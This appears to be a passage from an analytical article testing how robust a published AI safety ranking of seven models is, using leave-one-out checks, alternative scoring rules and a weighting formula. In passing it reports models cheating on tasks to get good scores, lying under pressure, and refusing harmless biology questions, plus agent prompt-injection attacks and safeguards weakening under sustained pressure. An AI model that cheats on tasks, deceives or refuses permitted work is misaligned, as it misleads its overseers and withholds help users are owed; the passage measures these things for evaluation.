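Claude leads GPT-5.5 by 7.48 points. In the table, a positive gap means that Claude is safer:

| Test | Gap | Part of Claude's lead | Claude's lead without this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | −3.0 | −0.50 | 9.58 |
| Virology refusal | +41.7 | +6.95 | 0.64 |
| Miscalibration | +13.8 | +2.30 | 6.22 |
| MASK | −7.2 | −1.20 | 10.42 |
| Machiavelli | −4.0 | −0.67 | 9.78 |
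| TextQuests Harm | +3.6 | +0.60 | 8.26 |

Virology refusal accounts for 93 per cent of Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, and each model is better on three of the six tests. Claude nevertheless passes the leave-one-out test. Without virology refusal it still leads, by 33.3 to 33.9, because its advantage on miscalibration is almost as large as GPT-5.5's three advantages combined, and its advantage on TextQuests more than covers the difference.

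The 0.64 lead is too small to rely on, so the two models are best treated as tied on the five remaining tests. The center's table gives no margins of error, and a change of a few points on any one of those tests would reverse the lead.

Leaving out two tests at a time gives 15 more versions, and Claude loses first place in three of them. Without virology refusal and miscalibration, GPT-5.5 leads with 32.0 to Claude's 34.6. Without virology refusal and TextQuests, the two are nearly level again, with GPT-5.5 just ahead at 36.3 to 36.4. Without Agent Red Teaming and MASK, Grok comes first with 36.0 to Claude's 36.8. A reader might leave out that last pair because both tests put a model under pressure, and the reader wants to know how models behave when nobody is trying to make them misbehave.

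### The places below first

Leaving out one test at a time has more effect lower down. Each column below shows the places when the named test is missing:

| Model | All six tests | Agent Red Teaming | Virology refusal | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
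| GLM | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mistral | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Grok's scores are the most uneven. It refuses more than half of the virology questions and does little harm in TextQuests, but attacks on it as an agent nearly always succeed, and it lies under pressure far more often than GPT-5.5 does. Readers can't see these differences in its average of 47.1. Without its two strengths, virology refusal and TextQuests, it averages 58.7 and falls to fifth place, barely ahead of DeepSeek at 58.8.

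GPT-5.5 and Grok are therefore next to each other in the ranking for almost opposite reasons. A company that lets an agent read e-mail from strangers has a strong reason to choose GPT-5.5, which scores 41.5 on Agent Red Teaming against Grok's 90.1. But Grok refuses plain questions about dangerous viruses far more often than GPT-5.5 does. The 4.8-point gap between their averages doesn't help a reader who is concerned with either one of these risks.

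GLM's lead over Gemini resembles A's lead over B in the earlier example. Gemini is safer on four of the six tests, but GLM scores 15.8 on MASK and Gemini scores 53.8. That difference adds 6.3 points to GLM's lead, which is more than the total lead of 3.2.

Dominance holds in only three of the 21 pairs: GPT-5.5 dominates DeepSeek, and Grok and Gemini each dominate Mistral. Claude ranks first but dominates no other model, because every other model does better than it on at least one test.

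### Other ways of combining the scores

In the table, the geometric mean and the minimum use safety scores (100 minus the risk score). For the average rank, the safest model on each test ranks first. A negative z-score means a model is safer than average.

| Model | Published average | Geometric mean of safety scores | Lowest safety score | Average rank | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
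| Claude | 34.8 | 63.7 | 44.0 | 2.67 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 51.1 | 16.0 | 2.33 | −0.60 |
| Grok | 47.1 | 44.1 | 9.9 | 3.00 | −0.55 |
| GLM | 54.5 | 27.8 | 1.6 | 4.50 | +0.14 |
| Gemini | 57.7 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 4.00 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 60.2 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 | +0.44 |
| Mistral | 69.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | +1.22 |

The geometric mean and the minimum both keep the first five models in the published order. They tie DeepSeek and Mistral for last at zero, because neither model refused any virology questions. Claude gains most from these rules because it has no very bad score. Its lowest, 56.0, is on Machiavelli, where every model does poorly.

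The agreement is less impressive for GLM and Gemini. Their safety scores on virology refusal are 1.6 and 0.5, so close to zero that a small difference has a large effect on the geometric mean. If Gemini had refused 2 per cent of the questions instead of 0.5, its geometric mean would have been 28.4 and it would have ranked above GLM.

Average rank puts GPT-5.5 first, mostly because of Machiavelli. GPT-5.5 scores 52.0 on that test and Claude 56.0, but GPT-5.5 ranks four places above Claude because three other models fall between them. On virology refusal, Claude leads by 41.7 points but ranks only two places higher, because only Grok falls between them. If Claude and GPT-5.5 were the only entries, each would win three tests and they would tie. GPT-5.5's first place therefore depends on how other companies' models score, which makes it a weak argument against Claude's lead.

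### What happens under every set of weights

Random draws can estimate how often one model beats another when all sets of weights are equally likely. For two models there is also an exact formula. Let dᵢ be the first model's advantage over the second on test i, counted as positive when the first is safer, and suppose that no two of the dᵢ are equal. The share of all possible weightings in which the first model wins is

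P = Σ over dᵢ > 0 of ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ dᵢ / (dᵢ − dⱼ)

The proof starts from the spreadsheet recipe for random weights, which draws a value Eᵢ = −ln u for each test and divides it by the total. Each Eᵢ follows the exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Dividing by a positive total cannot change a sign, so the first model wins exactly when

T = Σ dᵢEᵢ > 0

For values of s close to zero, the average of e^(s·dᵢEᵢ) is 1/(1 − s·dᵢ). The draws are independent, so the average of e^(sT) is the product of these terms. Partial fractions turn the product into a sum:

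∏ⱼ 1/(1 − s·dⱼ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ/(1 − s·dᵢ), where Aᵢ = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ dᵢ/(dᵢ − dⱼ)

Each term on the right is Aᵢ times the corresponding average for dᵢEᵢ alone. Because a function of this kind determines the distribution it comes from, the density of T is the sum of the densities of the dᵢEᵢ, each multiplied by Aᵢ. When dᵢ is positive, dᵢEᵢ is always positive, so its term adds Aᵢ to the probability that T is positive. The terms with negative dᵢ add nothing, so P is the sum of the Aᵢ for the positive dᵢ.

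With two tests, the formula is easy to check by hand. If the first model leads by 3 points on one test and trails by 1 on the other, it wins whenever the first test has more than a quarter of the weight, which matches the formula's result of 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The formula also reproduces the earlier results for A and C against B, 47 and 95 per cent. A test on which the two models tie drops out of the calculation. If two of the dᵢ are equal but not zero, changing one of them slightly avoids division by zero.

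Against GPT-5.5, Claude has three positive differences:

| Test | dᵢ | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Virology refusal | 41.7 | 1.187 |
| Miscalibration | 13.8 | −0.280 |
| TextQuests Harm | 3.6 | 0.003 |
| Sum | | 0.910 |

Claude is safer in 91 per cent of all weightings. (The separate terms are not probabilities, so they can be negative or exceed 1.) The next table gives the same figure for every pair of neighbours, together with Foster and colleagues' measure, the share of the total weight that a critic could move to any one test without reversing the order:

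| Leader and rival | Lead | Weight a critic could move | Weightings the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude over GPT-5.5 | 7.48 | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 over Grok | 4.78 | 11% | 65% |
| Grok over GLM | 7.45 | 19% | 76% |
| GLM over Gemini | 3.17 | 28% | 63% |
| Gemini over DeepSeek | 2.55 | 11% | 72% |
| DeepSeek over Mistral | 9.04 | 57% | 98% |

The size of a model's overall lead doesn't reliably show how easily that lead could be reversed. Grok leads GLM by almost exactly as much as Claude leads GPT-5.5, but Grok trails GLM by 32.5 points on MASK and 14.3 on Agent Red Teaming, while Claude's largest deficit against GPT-5.5 on any test is 7.2 points.

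The formula compares two models at a time, so it can only set limits on the share of weightings in which Claude beats all the others. Claude loses to GPT-5.5 in 9.0 per cent of weightings, to Grok in 5.4 per cent, and to each of the others in a negligible share. It therefore comes first in 85 to 91 per cent of weightings.

If the weights typically stay within about five percentage points of equal (an α of 10 with six tests), Claude ranks above GPT-5.5 in almost every draw, and GPT-5.5 ranks above Grok in roughly 89 per cent of draws, by a normal approximation. An ordinary disagreement about the weights could still change second place. If the weight on virology refusal rises from 16.7 per cent to more than 25.5 per cent, with the other five tests sharing the rest equally, Grok moves ahead of GPT-5.5.

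### Which places are secure

Four of the combining rules (the plain average, z-scores, the geometric mean and average rank) give 28 versions of the index, because each can be applied to all six tests or with any one test left out. These versions don't use the minimum because it ignores most of the data.

| Model | Published place | Best and worst place | Versions in which it has its published place to itself |
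|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1–3 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1–3 | 15 |
| Grok | 3 | 1–5 | 17 |
| GLM | 4 | 3–5 | 17 |
| Gemini | 5 | 4–6 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5–6 | 21 |
| Mistral | 7 | 6–7 | 22 |

Mistral's best rank is a tie for sixth with DeepSeek, which happens only when both score zero under a geometric mean. DeepSeek is always fifth or sixth. Claude and GPT-5.5 are in the top three every time.

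Claude stays first under the index's own rule whichever single test is left out. Under other rules, its first place is likely but not certain. Switching to z-scores leaves the published order unchanged, and Claude also stays first if Agent Red Teaming is left out of the plain average. Making both changes puts Grok first. Z-scores make a point on TextQuests worth far more because the scores there have a small spread, and without Agent Red Teaming, less offsets Grok's excellent TextQuests result. Most of Claude's other losses occur under average rank, which has the weakness already described.

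The order within two pairs, GPT-5.5 and Grok, and GLM and Gemini, is uncertain. A fair summary would put Claude first, GPT-5.5 and Grok next, then GLM and Gemini, then DeepSeek, then Mistral. However, Grok falls behind GLM on the plain average if the index leaves out virology refusal.

### Does virology refusal deserve its influence?

There is a good case for a high weight on biological misuse. A pandemic could kill people who never used a chatbot, while overconfidence on an academic question usually harms the person who asked it, so 30 per cent may be too little. If virology refusal had half the weight and the other tests a tenth each, Claude would lead with 37.8, and Grok (45.8) would be well ahead of GPT-5.5 (59.0).

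The test's influence comes from the spread of its scores, not from any judgement about pandemics. Two models score near 43, one scores 84, and four score 98 or above. If every developer trained its model to refuse these questions, the test would have almost no influence, even though the danger it covers would be just as serious.

It is also unclear how well refusals measure the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, objects that people often treat measures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes, and that 79 per cent of the benchmarks score safety as pass or fail, regardless of severity. The virology score is open to both objections. Suppose one model answers every question but gets only 20 per cent right, and another answers 84 per cent and gets half of those right. The first gives useful help on 20 per cent of the questions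 and the second on 42 per cent, yet the second has the better refusal score. Wrong answers can also do harm, but probably less than correct ones.

One way to allow for this is to bring capability into the score. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe a public index in which the reader can do so with a slider. If s is a model's safety score and c its score on a general capability index, the result is

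s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where w runs from 0 (safety only) to 1 (capability only). With w at 0.5, two models that both score 60 for safety get 65 if their capability is 30 and 49 if it is 60. The formula expresses a sensible idea, that the same lapse is more dangerous in a more capable model, but general capability is a rough substitute for knowledge of virology. For this test, the center could count the share of questions on which a model gives a correct answer, since it already has the answers.

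A model's refusal of direct questions is also weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. Grok refuses 56 per cent of the virology questions but has one of the worst scores on Agent Red Teaming. If similar attacks got past its virology refusals, those refusals would stop only people who ask once and give up. This is only a possibility, because the two tests cover different situations. However, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan found in December 2026 that newer models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

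Finally, the index does not penalize models for refusing too much. HELM Safety includes XSTest for that purpose, but a model that refused every question about viruses, including a student's homework, would score zero on the center's test, the best possible result. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, pairs every malicious request with a harmless counterpart. It ranks models by risk and lists the over-refusal score in parentheses beside the risk score. This approach would also suit the Risk Index, and it would show whether Claude's 42.3 reflects an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or general caution about biology.

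Virology refusal therefore belongs in the index, and biological misuse probably deserves more weight than calibration, but this score is too crude to be the only one given that extra weight. The choice of weight has a limited effect on first place, since raising it helps Claude and removing the test leaves Claude level with GPT-5.5. It affects Grok most, which ranks second if virology refusal counts heavily and fourth if it is left out.

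### Whether newer models finish in the same order

Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. The center's July newsletter reported the release of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, and Gray Swan's December results covered GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. A score applies only to the version tested, and newer versions are not always safer.

Emmerson and colleagues' index, published in September 2026, is a useful comparison because it uses different tests on mostly newer models. It draws 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and sorts them under the four risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The index never counts answers to an item's published wording, which the models might have seen in training. Software rewords each item, changes its tone or framing, asks the model to reconsider,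 and places the request in an invented workplace scenario. The average view uses all these versions. The worst-case view averages the model's lowest score on each item.

Averaging each developer's models gives the following results, where higher is safer:

| Developer | Models tested in 2026 | Average view | Worst-case view | Place of its model in the Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9 | 73.2 | 1 |
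| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-oss-120b | 84.3 | 66.6 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, Grok 4.3 | 79.4 | 60.6 | 3 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2, GLM 5 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B | 73.0 | 51.8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4 Flash | 62.3 | 32.3 | 6 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5, Small 4 | 46.4 | 18.4 | 7 |

The seven developers rank in the same order on the worst-case view as on the Risk Index. On the average view, only xAI and Z.ai swap places, and their order was already doubtful after the earlier checks. The developers' order is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the center's six tests.

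The agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent measurements would be. Both indices reward refusals of harmful requests, so a developer that trains its models to refuse readily scores higher on both. When an item needs a judge, Emmerson and colleagues use one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, the two developers that score best. They compared the judges with two human raters on about 95 answers, and the judges agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human check of 96 altered items found that 17 per cent no longer tested the same harm. Among the items about manipulation, the share was a third.

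A developer's newer model did not always score higher. Grok 4.5 scores 59.3 in the worst case, below Grok 4.3 at 61.9, and GLM 5.2 scores 58.0, below GLM 5 at 61.4. Anyone choosing a model needs that model's own score, even if the developer's rank has been stable.

The newest tests cover cheating on a task to get a good score, which the Risk Index leaves out. iAfrica reports that on Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half. Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting hidden instructions, with attacks succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, so no developer leads on both measures.

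Two tests of cheating can also disagree. The center has built its own, CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest cheating probability, 11 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must have scored 39 or more, yet OpenAI's models took the top places on Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have covered different versions, and OpenAI's models changed quickly. According to the center's July newsletter, the evaluator METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. Adding a test of cheating to the Risk Index would fill a gap, but OpenAI could move up or down depending on which test was chosen.

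An average can also understate the importance of differences between low rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that small rates add up because agents have many chances to cheat each day. Over 100 independent chances, a model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent probability of cheating at least once, compared with 98 per cent for a model with a rate of 4.1 per cent. The 3.3-point gap between their rates would change a six-test average by about half a point.

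### What to publish beside the average

The most useful addition is every model's score on every test, printed next to the average. The six scores show differences between GPT-5.5 and Grok that can't be seen in their averages. Individual scores also help readers follow one developer over time. Stanford HAI reports that training techniques aimed at improving one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, so an unchanged average may hide a gain on one test and a loss on another.

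Each model's worst score should be reported with the name of the test that produced it, because it can separate models with similar averages. In Emmerson and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but they score 35.8 and 50.3 in the worst case. Across all 18 models, the worst case is 14 to 37 points below the average. Some of that gap is arithmetic, since the lowest of several noisy scores is always below their mean, so comparing worst cases between models is more informative than the size of the gap.

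A rank range needs a statement of what varied, since a range without its list of versions means very little. For the seven complete models, a compact version of the Risk Index could look like this, with the ranges from the 28 versions above:

| Model | Average risk | Rank range | Worst score | Test with the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 1–3 | 56.0 | Machiavelli |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 1–3 | 84.0 | Virology refusal |
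| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 1–5 | 90.1 | Agent Red Teaming |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 3–5 | 98.4 | Virology refusal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 4–6 | 99.5 | Virology refusal |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 5–6 | 100.0 | Virology refusal |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.3 | 6–7 | 100.0 | Virology refusal |

Qwen would appear below the others, with its five scores, a dash for the missing one and no place.

Readers also need to know what the number leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their dashboard, which offers the average and the worst case and links every score to its tests. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the volunteers judged their own understanding, so the true figure could well be lower. For the Risk Index, a line under the table could state that none of the six tests measures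 cheating or the refusal of harmless requests.
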